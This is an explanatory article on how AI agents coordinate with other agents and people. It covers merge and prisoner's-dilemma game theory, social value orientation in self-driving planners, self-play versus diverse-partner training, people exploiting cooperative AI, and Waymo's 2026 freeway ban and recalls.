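# AI systems among other agents and people: coordination and fairness on roads, in markets and in other shared systems

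## What changes when an AI system shares its environment with other agents?

Many AI systems now share their environments with other AI systems and people. Self-driving cars share roads with human drivers, rival shops' pricing programs compete with each other, and software agents with different owners run on the same computers. Computer scientists call any such arrangement a multi-agent system. They study these systems using machine learning and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

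When a car joins a busy motorway from a slip road, its driver has to get into the main lane before the slip road ends. The drivers already in that lane have their own destinations and would rather not brake. Nobody wants a crash, so their interests overlap, but they have no common goal. Gal and Grosz (2022) make this point about self-driving cars in *Multi-Agent Systems*. Research on collaboration defines a team by its shared overarching goal, so a self-driving car and the drivers and pedestrians around it are not a team. Team members have a reason to tell each other their plans, but a merging car can't rely on other drivers to do so.

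### Agents, policies and rewards

An *agent* is a system or person that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of aims. A human driver is an agent, and so is the software that steers a self-driving car. An AI agent usually acts on behalf of a *principal*, the person or organisation it works for and can take instructions from, such as the car's passenger or the company that runs it. Anyone else affected by the agent's actions is a *third party*, who usually can't give it instructions. Gal and Grosz imagine a ride-sharing company that takes software written to keep volunteers working on science projects and uses it on drivers who are about to quit for the day. The company is the principal, and the tired drivers and anyone they might hit are third parties.

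An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train one by trial and error, which is called *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries an action and receives a number, the *reward*, and the training procedure makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. For a merging car, the engineers might give points for progress and deduct some for harsh braking and many more for a collision. A large language model (LLM) agent uses a model trained on text to choose its actions and tools to carry them out. It has a policy too, though nobody wrote it down as rules.

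The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the car is and how fast it moves), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward,

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

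where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

A *Markov game* extends this model to several agents, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that the definition needs only two changes. The single action becomes a *joint action*, one choice from each agent, and the next state depends on all of these choices. The single reward becomes a list with one number per agent. On the motorway, the merging car speeds up while the car behind the gap brakes. Both actions affect whether the gap stays open, and the two drivers value the result differently. Garrido-Merchán traces everything hard about learning among other agents to these two changes.

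### The merge game

The smallest Markov game has one state and one decision. Suppose the merging driver and the nearest driver on the main road must each choose, at the same moment, whether to go or yield. The numbers below are illustrative, with the merging driver's payoff first in each cell.

| | Main-road driver goes | Main-road driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
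| **Merging driver yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a *mixed-motive setting*, meaning that the drivers' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want to avoid the −10, but each would rather be the one who goes.

The usual way to analyse such a table is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It is an equilibrium for the merging driver to go and the other to yield, because the merging driver would drop from 3 to 0 by yielding and the other would drop from 1 to −10 by going. The reverse is also an equilibrium, by symmetry. The other two outcomes are not, because either driver could gain by going when both yield, or by yielding when both go.

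In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If the other driver goes with probability $p$, going earns $3 - 13p$ on average and yielding earns $p$. These are equal when $p = 3/14$, or about 21 per cent. At that rate, the drivers crash in nearly 5 per cent of encounters and both wait in 62 per cent, and each averages only 0.21. An agent at equilibrium may therefore earn 3, 1 or 0.21. Garrido-Merchán likewise concludes from a similar game that "converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about performance.

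The drivers need to settle who goes first, and the payoffs in the table don't determine that. Both orderly outcomes are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that neither driver can do better without the other doing worse, and the payoffs in each add up to 4. An outside signal would help, such as a light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, chosen by a fair coin. Each driver would do best to obey it, and each would average 2. A *convention*, one of several workable patterns that people follow because others do, also settles who goes first, without a light. But a convention that always favours the main road gives the driver on that road 3 and the other driver 1 every time. Whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness, which arises even when nobody has behaved badly.

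Engineers can model merging as a game between a self-driving car and a driver on the main road. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) let the car yield or merge and the driver yield or accelerate. The payoffs combine travel time, comfort and safety, with a penalty if both vehicles yield or both go ahead. The car doesn't know whether the driver intends to yield, so it starts with a moderate estimate of the driver's aggressiveness and predicts a reaction. It then refines the estimate by observing whether the other vehicle speeds up.

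Other designs decide in advance which vehicle leads. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one for dense traffic in which the merging car is the leader and the main-lane vehicle is the follower. In simulation, this design merges efficiently. Liu and colleagues object that on a real road it is ambiguous who leads. That seems right, and it is the selection problem again, since both drivers must agree on who leads before the leader-follower model works.

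Agents with identical aims can also fail to coordinate. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents receive the same reward and each picks one of three actions. They get 10 if both pick the first, 6 if both pick the second and 4 if both pick the third. They lose 20 if one picks the first and the other the second, and any other mismatch gets them 0. A central controller would choose the first action for both. But if each agent learns separately while its partner is still experimenting at random, the first action averages −3.3, the second −4.7 and the third 1.3. Both agents settle on the third and get 4, because trying for 10 risks losing 20 while the partner remains unpredictable.

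### Why other learners make the environment move

Gal and Grosz describe the traditional design of a single AI agent as a cycle in which the agent acts, observes what changed, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. This design treats other agents as part of the environment, which is sound for a learner as long as the others don't change how they behave. More precisely, Garrido-Merchán states that if every other agent keeps to a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the usual learning methods apply.

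Suppose instead that two companies in the merge game train their cars at the same time, one fleet on slip roads and one on the main road, and both fleets begin by yielding 90 per cent of the time. Going then earns $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 10 = 1.7$ on average and yielding earns 0.1, so both fleets learn to go more often. By the time each goes in half of all encounters, going earns −3.5 and yielding 0.5. The road hasn't changed, but each fleet learned to go because the other usually yielded, and that stopped being true as both fleets learned.

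This is called non-stationarity, and Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the field's textbook, discuss it as one of four main challenges, along with the choice among several equilibria. In practice, stored experience becomes outdated because it records how agents behaved under policies they have since dropped. Learning is also limited in theory. Garrido-Merchán reports a theorem that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 about agents that know their own payoffs and see what others do but don't know the others' payoffs. Under these conditions, no fixed, deterministic learning rule without memory reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rules that use some memory and randomness can get further, but the theorem does mean that a guarantee for one kind of game is little evidence that a rule will work in another.

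Liu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that a human driver's style stays constant. That assumption is reasonable for the few seconds of one merge, but much less so over a year in which local drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the merge game the trouble is that there are too many good equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950, has only one equilibrium and it is bad. Each agent can cooperate or defect:

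| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **One defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so both defect and get 1, though both would have got 3 by cooperating. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. Drivers can face one when each takes the quickest route through a congested town.

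No signal or convention solves this, because agents who agree to cooperate still each have a reason to break the agreement. The game itself has to change, and one way to change it is to repeat it. Suppose the other agent plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies whatever its partner did last. Steady cooperation earns $3/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Defecting every second round earns 5, then 0, then 5 again, for a total of $5/(1-\gamma^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.6$ the totals are 7.5 for cooperating and 7.81 for alternating, so alternating still earns more, as Garrido-Merchán also finds. Once $\gamma$ passes two thirds, cooperation earns more. Reciprocity therefore works between agents who expect to meet again and care enough about it, but two cars at a motorway junction may never meet again.

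A designer can also make cooperation stable by changing the rewards. If each agent receives the sum of both payoffs, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán insists on reporting this as a change to the problem, since the agents no longer have their original aims. Changing the rewards also requires someone with authority over both agents, and separate principals may not want their agents to value a stranger's payoff as much as their own.

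Escaping the bad equilibrium can also harm third parties. If the two agents are rival shops and "cooperate" means charging a high price, the equilibrium that is bad for the shops gives their customers low prices. The table doesn't include the customers' payoffs.

Equilibrium also doesn't reliably predict what people do. Gal and Grosz found that people's willingness to accept an offer in a negotiation depends on traits such as altruism and selfishness, and that computer agents that accounted for those traits did better than agents playing the equilibrium strategy.

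### Dividing the gains

Suppose the two drivers in the merge game meet every morning and can agree on how often each goes first. Equal turns give each an average of 2, and neither has an obvious reason to object. Now suppose the merging driver's errand is more urgent, so that going first is worth 6 to that driver instead of 3. Comparing the drivers' payoffs requires the large assumption that they are measured on a common scale.

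| Rule | Merging driver | Main-road driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total: merging driver always first | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Equal turns | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Equal payoffs: merging driver first on 2 days in 7 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 4.86 |

Each rule avoids every crash and stand-off, but switching from one to another always leaves somebody worse off. The drivers agree that they should coordinate but can still disagree about which principle should decide the terms. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) distinguishes such bargaining problems from purely cooperative games and simple social dilemmas, where this kind of disagreement doesn't arise. It expresses each principle as a *welfare function*, a formula that turns everyone's payoffs into one number for ranking outcomes, and locates the main obstacle to cooperation in asymmetric bargaining problems like this one.

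This kind of disagreement can make both sides worse off, as well as leave somebody feeling cheated. Say one company builds the merging car to seek the largest total, so it always goes, and another builds the main-road car to take equal turns, so it goes every second day. Both principles are defensible, but every second day both cars go. Over time the merging car averages −2 and the main-road car −4.5, which is worse for both than any row of the table.

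### What "maximise the objective" leaves open

For a single agent, "maximise the objective" means choosing the policy with the largest expected total reward. With several agents, each combination of policies produces a list of rewards, one for each agent, and there is no single way to rank these lists. Pareto-optimality rules out (1, 1) when (3, 3) is possible, because both agents do better, but it can't rank (3, 1) against (1, 3). "Optimal" has the same meaning as it does for a single agent only when all agents share one reward, which is not the case for motorists, shops or the owners of software agents.

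Garrido-Merchán applies several common criteria to the prisoner's dilemma. Nash equilibrium selects mutual defection, with a total payoff of 2. Maximizing the total payoff and maximizing the worse-off agent's payoff both select mutual cooperation, with a total of 6. Pareto-optimality rules out only mutual defection. A designer who asks only that the agents "reach equilibrium" has picked that outcome, probably without noticing.

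Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) argued in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that research on learning among agents was pursuing several distinct agendas that should be kept separate. Twenty years later, Garrido-Merchán considers their critique unanswered and recommends that researchers state their goal before choosing an algorithm. On a motorway, the goal depends on who chooses it. A carmaker can train its system to shorten its passengers' journeys, given a guess about how other drivers will respond. A road authority has to consider the drivers on both sides of a merge, and no reward signal determines how to weigh one group against the other. Gal and Grosz leave that choice to the societies in which the systems operate.

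## How can an AI system act well among people it cannot control?

A carmaker can retrain its own software but not the drivers its cars will meet, so each car has to predict what those drivers will do. Their actions depend partly on what the car itself does.

### Prediction and reaction

A merging car has no access to other drivers' intentions. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that it has to infer them from motion, context and the traffic rules. A planner that allows for people's reactions repeats four steps:

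1. It measures where nearby vehicles are and how fast they are moving.
2. It lists a few things each driver might do next, and estimates how likely each one is from the driver's motion so far.
3. For each action open to the car, it predicts how the other drivers would respond.
4. It picks the action with the best expected result, carries out the first moment of it and starts again.

In the merge game, the merging car is better off going only if the other driver is more than 11/14, or about 79 per cent, likely to yield. Suppose the car starts with an estimate of 50 per cent and then sees the other vehicle slow a little. If drivers who are about to yield slow like this four times as often as drivers who aren't, the estimate rises to 80 per cent and the car goes.

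But the other driver's choice also depends on the car. A driver who would have kept going may brake when the merging car indicates and edges over, so the planner needs a separate estimate of the driver's response to each of its own possible actions, which is the purpose of the third step. In the *To Signal or Not to Signal* model, a vehicle on the main road simulates the encounter twice, once blocking the other vehicle and once letting it in, then reasons backwards from the results to its best action. The other driver is making similar guesses about the car. According to *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, drivers quickly negotiate a merge through their vehicles' movements as well as by signalling, and a driver who is too cautious or too aggressive can be misunderstood.

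### Robots that freeze and cars that push

Many planners skip the third step and treat people as moving obstacles. This takes less computing, but it fails in a crowd. Suppose a delivery robot 0.8 metres wide wants to pass between two people who are 1.5 metres apart. Because their paths are uncertain, the robot adds a safety margin around each person that grows by 0.2 metres for every second it looks ahead. If it looks more than 1.75 seconds ahead, the margins leave a gap too narrow for it to pass through. With enough people around, the margins cover every route and the robot stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes it partly to such overcautious predictions.

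Better forecasts of each person's path don't stop the robot from freezing. If two people are walking 0.6 metres apart, the robot has no room to pass between them, even with a perfect forecast of their present course. A human pedestrian would head for the gap anyway and expect them to move aside a little. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) calls this joint collision avoidance, and its method predicts everyone's paths together instead of one at a time. According to *Frozone* (2020), the earliest work on freezing concluded that a robot must count on people to adjust their paths too.

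In an experiment described in *Look Further* (2026), people rated a robot that stopped for them as the most polite and the most trusted, and rated one that passed them fast lowest on both. But a robot that stops for everybody won't get through a busy corridor. The robot in *Look Further* starts making room when a person is still 8 metres away, so that there is less need for anyone to stop later.

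The best method also depends on the situation. *RESONATE* (2026) tested eight robot controllers in eight kinds of encounter with people, five times each, for 320 physical runs. The most reliable controller was a classical one that penalizes paths through a zone around each person. Another, which combines a planner that looks ahead with a model in which people repel each other like particles, best balanced robustness, efficiency and social acceptance. The trade-offs changed from one scenario to the next, so a good result in a corridor may not carry over to a doorway.

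A planner that counts on people to give way can, in effect, learn to bully them. Suppose the merging car's planner assumes that the main-road driver will always respond sensibly. Once the car is clearly going, that driver gets 1 by yielding and −10 by crashing, so even a selfish driver would yield. The planner would therefore choose to go every time, expecting to collect 3.

Some drivers won't react in time. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them don't, forcing a way in earns $3 - 13\varepsilon$, against 1 for waiting behind a driver who keeps going. The car would force its way in unless more than 15 per cent of drivers failed to react, which is far too dangerous. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 1,000 lowers that limit to 0.2 per cent. This makes the car much safer, but it still pushes in front of everyone who reliably brakes. To stop that, the designer has to give some weight to the other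 driver's payoff.

### Social value orientation

Social psychologists have a measure for this weight. *Social value orientation* (SVO) describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and someone else, and it can be written as an angle $\varphi$:

$$\text{utility} = \cos(\varphi) \times \text{own payoff} + \sin(\varphi) \times \text{other's payoff}.$$

At 0° an agent counts only its own payoff, at 45° it counts both payoffs equally, and at 90° it counts only the other's. At −45° it counts the other's gain as a loss.

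Suppose the merging driver has an urgent errand. If the main-road driver holds speed, the main-road driver's payoff is 3 and the merging driver's is 1. If the main-road driver opens a gap, the payoffs are 1 and 6, respectively. The table gives the main-road driver's utility for each choice.

| Main-road driver | Angle | Hold speed | Open a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 1.41 | −3.54 |
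| Egoistic | 0° | 3 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 2.83 | 4.95 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 1 | 6 |

The choice switches at about 22°, where $\tan(\varphi) = 2/5$. If the errand isn't urgent and going first is worth only 3 to the merging driver, the switch comes at 45°. The same driver may therefore open a gap for one car and not for another, and an observer who misjudges what is at stake will also misjudge how much the driver cares about others.

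Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used this measure in a self-driving car's planner. Their program learned from recorded traffic what drivers value, such as progress and comfort. To estimate a particular driver's angle, it tries several candidates, predicts the path each would produce and favours the one closest to the path the driver actually takes. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium among the vehicles' plans. Schwarting and colleagues avoided a leader-follower model, partly for the reason Liu and colleagues gave and partly because it gives the leader indirect control over the follower.

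The researchers tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Compared with a baseline that treated other vehicles as obstacles that keep to their lanes, a game between purely selfish drivers cut the mean squared error in predicted position by 5 per cent. Giving each driver the best-fitting fixed angle, which represents how much they care about other drivers, cut it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge cut it by 25 per cent. Most of the gain came from letting this angle differ between drivers. Because the measure squares the errors, a 25 per cent cut means that the typical error in position fell by only about 13 per cent. These results concern prediction, and the self-driving car itself drove only in simulation.

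In one of the merges, the angle makes the main-road driver look selfish at first, prosocial a few seconds later while dropping back, and selfish again after the other car has merged. A person's character hardly changes that fast, so the angle seems to describe what the driver is doing at the moment. That helps with predicting the next few seconds but is weak evidence of the driver's values.

Later researchers have kept the idea but disagreed about its form. *SocialTraj* (2025) feeds an estimated angle into a newer kind of path predictor and assumes that drivers' preferences stay stable over short periods. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that one angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anybody's payoff, including their own. The objection is sound because an angle records only the ratio of concern for oneself to concern for others, not the strength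 of either. *SocialDriveGen* also points out that drivers usually can't see where others are going. They can consider a stranger's safety and comfort, but can hardly take into account whether the stranger is late for work.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) puts SVO into written instructions for an AI driver at an intersection. The scale runs from 0° (aggressive) to 90° (accommodating), and the two drivers' angles should add up to about 90°. If both drivers are too accommodating, the AI should speed up as long as this doesn't cause a collision. If both are too aggressive, it should slow down. At the start, positions and speeds determine who has the advantage. These instructions serve as a convention for deciding who goes first, which the merge game lacked.

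There is still little evidence from real traffic. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications on cooperating vehicles and found that most evaluation still relies on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

### Practising with the wrong partners

An agent can also learn to deal with others by practice, without an explicit model of their preferences. The easiest practice partner to provide is a copy of itself, and this method, called self-play, has produced champion programs for chess and Go. It works less well for coordination. In the merge game, suppose the cars in one training run learn that the merging car goes first, and those in another learn that the main-road car does. Each pair scores a perfect 4 together, without either car ever having to find out what its partner is going to do. But if a merging car from the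 first run meets a main-road car from the second, both will go, and each gets −10.

In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and must deliver soups quickly. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when they played with a model that imitated human players, they did much worse than agents trained to work with that model. The pattern was the same but weaker in tests with real people. The agents trained with the human model gained mainly by adapting to how their partner played.

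Varied partners can teach the same skill. Suppose a merging car trains with main-road cars from both of the runs above, in equal numbers. Always going scores −3.5 on average, and always yielding scores 0.5. If the car waits to see what its partner is doing and then responds, it averages 2, scoring 3 with partners that yield and 1 with those that go. Training therefore rewards responding to the partner's behavior. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind applied this idea to the cooking game. They trained many agents from different random starting points and kept early, clumsy versions along with the finished ones. An agent trained with this collection scored higher with people than self-play agents did, and people preferred it as a partner. It also did better than agents trained with imitations of human players, although its own training included no human play.

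Unlike drivers, however, the cooks in Overcooked want the same thing. When goals differ, one agent can take advantage of another that adapts to it.

### How people treat cooperative machines

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues examined whether people exploit cooperative AI agents. In nine experiments, nearly 2,000 participants played short games for money with what they knew to be either another person or an AI agent. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated as often as human players had.

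The clearest result came from a trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Among second players, 75 per cent chose the fair split when a human had trusted them, but only 34 per cent did when an AI had. They had expected at least as much cooperation from the AI, since 83 per cent had predicted that it would cooperate and 79 per cent had predicted that a human would.

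In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 49 per cent of the time with humans and 36 per cent with the AI. In the game of chicken, which has the same structure as the merge, the rates were 69 and 56 per cent. The rates did not differ significantly in a game where betraying a cooperative partner lowers one's own payoff but puts one ahead of the partner, so people apparently wanted the money and had no particular wish to beat a machine. In another of the games, people who exploited a cooperative AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a cooperative human.

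The evidence for traffic is weaker than the trust game suggests. The gap in the game of chicken was 13 percentage points and only moderately significant, and it shrank when the team repeated the game with different descriptions of the AI. Refusing to yield to a self-driving car may also delay a passenger, while taking points from an AI agent in a laboratory delays no one. The effect isn't universal either. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) didn't find it in Japan.

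### Driving assistance and taking turns

Automation can also change how people treat one another. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people steer small robot cars over the internet. Each pair's cars drove towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds, and players earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly. A car that left the road to let the other pass lost three quarters of its speed. Pairs could best share this loss by taking turns giving way.

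Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, some swerved automatically at the last moment, some did both and some did neither. Half of the pairs could also send "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" while driving. The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers took turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
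| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The payoffs explain part of this. Suppose a clear run is worth 10, swerving reduces that to 6, and a crash leaves both drivers with 0. A driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve. With automatic steering, if both drivers go straight, the system swerves both cars at the last moment and each driver gets, say, 7. A driver who goes straight then gets 7 or 10, depending on the other driver, and one who swerves gets 6 either way. Taking turns would still average 8 each, but in any single round neither driver has a selfish reason to give way.

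When the cars had both systems, going straight into the other car gave a lower payoff than swerving, so taking turns was again the best strategy. Players still rarely took turns, even when they could send messages, so payoffs don't fully explain their behavior. The researchers suggest that players no longer saw the encounter as a problem to solve together.

In a further test with 60 people, half of the pairs started with automatic steering and lost it after five rounds. Their willingness to give way didn't recover significantly in the remaining five. With only 15 pairs and five rounds, this is weak evidence at best about lasting habits. A follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared robot cars with virtual ones in 120 pairs, and again nobody took turns when using automatic steering.

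Automatic steering reduced crashes, and its users earned more than any other group, including the pairs who took turns. But players were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, regardless of earnings. In this game, at least, people valued courtesy for its own sake, and automatic steering removed the need for it. It is hard to say how much was lost as a result.

### Considerate without being a pushover

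Setting the car's own SVO angle to 45° can stop it from bullying other drivers. At that angle, the car weighs the other driver's payoff equally with its own. In the ordinary merge, it then has no preference between going first and going second, because the payoffs add up to 4 either way, and any risk of a collision tips it towards yielding. But drivers who notice this can go first every time and leave the car with a payoff of 1. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicly promising unconditional kindness from machines could encourage people to exploit them in this way. Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, says in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that self-driving cars will cause traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them in.

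The rule that two angles should add up to 90° has the same weakness. It makes the car more accommodating as the other driver becomes more aggressive, which prevents crashes but also rewards the aggression. To deter aggressive drivers, the car would have to become more aggressive in response.

The usual proposal is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only with those who cooperate. Tit-for-tat does this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where retaliating does the retaliator little harm. In the merge game, answering "go" with "go" means a loss of 10, and no reasonable designer would allow it. The car can still make its courtesy conditional. It can decline to open a gap for a driver who has been tailgating, and take its own turn when the way is clear. But it has to drive safely however others behave, which includes braking for someone who cuts in.

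There is also limited evidence that conditional cooperation works for machines. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which algorithms learned to get people to cooperate over repeated rounds, but cooperation collapsed once people knew they weren't playing with a human. They also cite a more encouraging experiment with an openly artificial robot that talked to its partners. People and the robot together cooperated more efficiently than people did among themselves, although people still cooperated less with the robot than with one another.

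Reciprocity also depends on the same car and driver meeting again, which is rare at a junction. A company's whole fleet could remember individual drivers, but that would mean tracking them. A driver who cuts in front of a car that always brakes gains the full 3 immediately, whatever the car does afterwards. The car can't take that gain away by itself, so any deterrent has to come from other people. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* considers the expectations of bystanders and penalties from the authorities as deterrents for pedestrians who exploit cautious cars.

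## Why do self-driving cars struggle with traffic's informal rules?

Drivers learn the written rules of the road from a handbook, but people also improvise in traffic. An officer waves cars through a red light, or drivers at a broken signal nod to each other to settle who goes next. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now meet such situations every day. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, observes that cars run by Waymo, the largest US operator and a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, handle normal conditions very well but get into trouble when something unexpected happens. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that the social part was always going to be the hard one.

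### The freeway ban of November 2026

On Friday 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on Interstate 280, near San Francisco, to clear debris. The officers used a traffic break, in which patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. A Waymo car came up to the stopped traffic, edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo returned to its lane. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the officers improvised the block and had no contact with Waymo before or after it.

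Around the same time, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited both incidents and objected most to the cars repeatedly entering work zones with people in them.

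The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said the same day that it had suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. The company pointed out that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways in the meantime with a trained specialist in the car.

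On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. These recalls are software updates, so the cars stay in service. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 cars were recalled, the whole fleet. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that cars entered closed lanes 11 times. Waymo's filing contained no final fix for the closed-lane problem, and on 28 November the cars were still off the freeways.

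Waymo had already tried to fix this in June, when it recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might enter closed freeway work zones (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). The November incidents suggest that the first repair was incomplete at best.

### Reading authority and gestures

Self-driving cars also struggle with formal rules. Before the June recall, Waymo cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Work zones are hard mainly because they are temporary. A lane that was open yesterday may be closed today, and the next crew may set out its cones differently.

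The traffic break is a better example of an informal rule. No sign announces it, and drivers from other states may never have seen one. Hogan hadn't when he first encountered one in California, but he guessed that an officer swerving with lights on didn't want drivers to race past. That guess requires thinking about what the officer is trying to achieve. A planner that only predicts where each vehicle will go next could predict every patrol car's path correctly and still find a gap to drive through. That may or may not be what went wrong on Interstate 280, but better path prediction alone wouldn't rule out this kind of failure.

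Self-driving cars also have to remember hand signals. Rivers reports that the cars failed to *stay* stopped when police signalled to them. Staying stopped is harder than stopping because an officer may hold up a hand and then turn to deal with another lane while the light goes green, and the car must keep waiting until the officer lets it go. The car also has to work out whether a gesture is meant for it or for the vehicle beside it.

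Obeying an officer can mean breaking another rule, such as by driving through a red light. Engineers can rank the rules, putting an officer's instructions first, then lights, then signs and lane markings. But the ranking helps only if the car can identify whose instructions it should follow. If it obeys anyone who waves, a prankster can send it through a red light. If it obeys only people in police uniform, it will ignore a road worker directing traffic around a crash. Hogan raises further cases, such as a car that loses sight of the officer, or a detour that leads onto a freeway where the car isn't allowed.

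Situations like these are rare for any one driver but common for a fleet. If each of 4,488 cars meets a traffic break once a year, the fleet meets about 12 a day. A puzzled human driver can often get by copying other drivers, but a car that is first in line has nobody to copy.

### When stopping makes things worse

A car that can't make sense of a scene can stop, which is usually safe for the car but may not be for others. On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about what it called a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases", and noted that human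 drivers who get in the way face fines and even jail. It named no company, and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear developers' solutions.

Part of the problem is whose interests the car takes into account. Suppose a car can't tell whether an officer is waving it through. Driving on carries a 1 in 100 chance of a minor collision, which the designers treat as equal to 1,000 minutes of delay, so the expected harm equals 10 minutes of delay. Waiting would delay the passenger by only two minutes, so a car that considers only its passenger should wait. But if 20 other drivers are stuck behind it for those two minutes, waiting causes 42 minutes of delay in total, and the harm is far greater if one of them is driving an ambulance.

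That doesn't mean the car should take the risk. Often it can pull over and wait, which is just as safe for the passenger and lets the drivers behind through. A planner that gives no weight to those drivers has no basis for choosing this over stopping in the lane.

Sometimes a driverless car can't get out of the way by itself. In August 2025, one stopped near an active grass fire close to Redwood City, and nobody could redirect it. A Highway Patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office.

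The largest failure of this kind came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Cortese's office reports that about 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, and that emergency workers who tried to reach driverless-car companies waited up to 53 minutes. Waymo said afterwards that its software follows the written rule, treating a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and some cars waited in the street for a reply.

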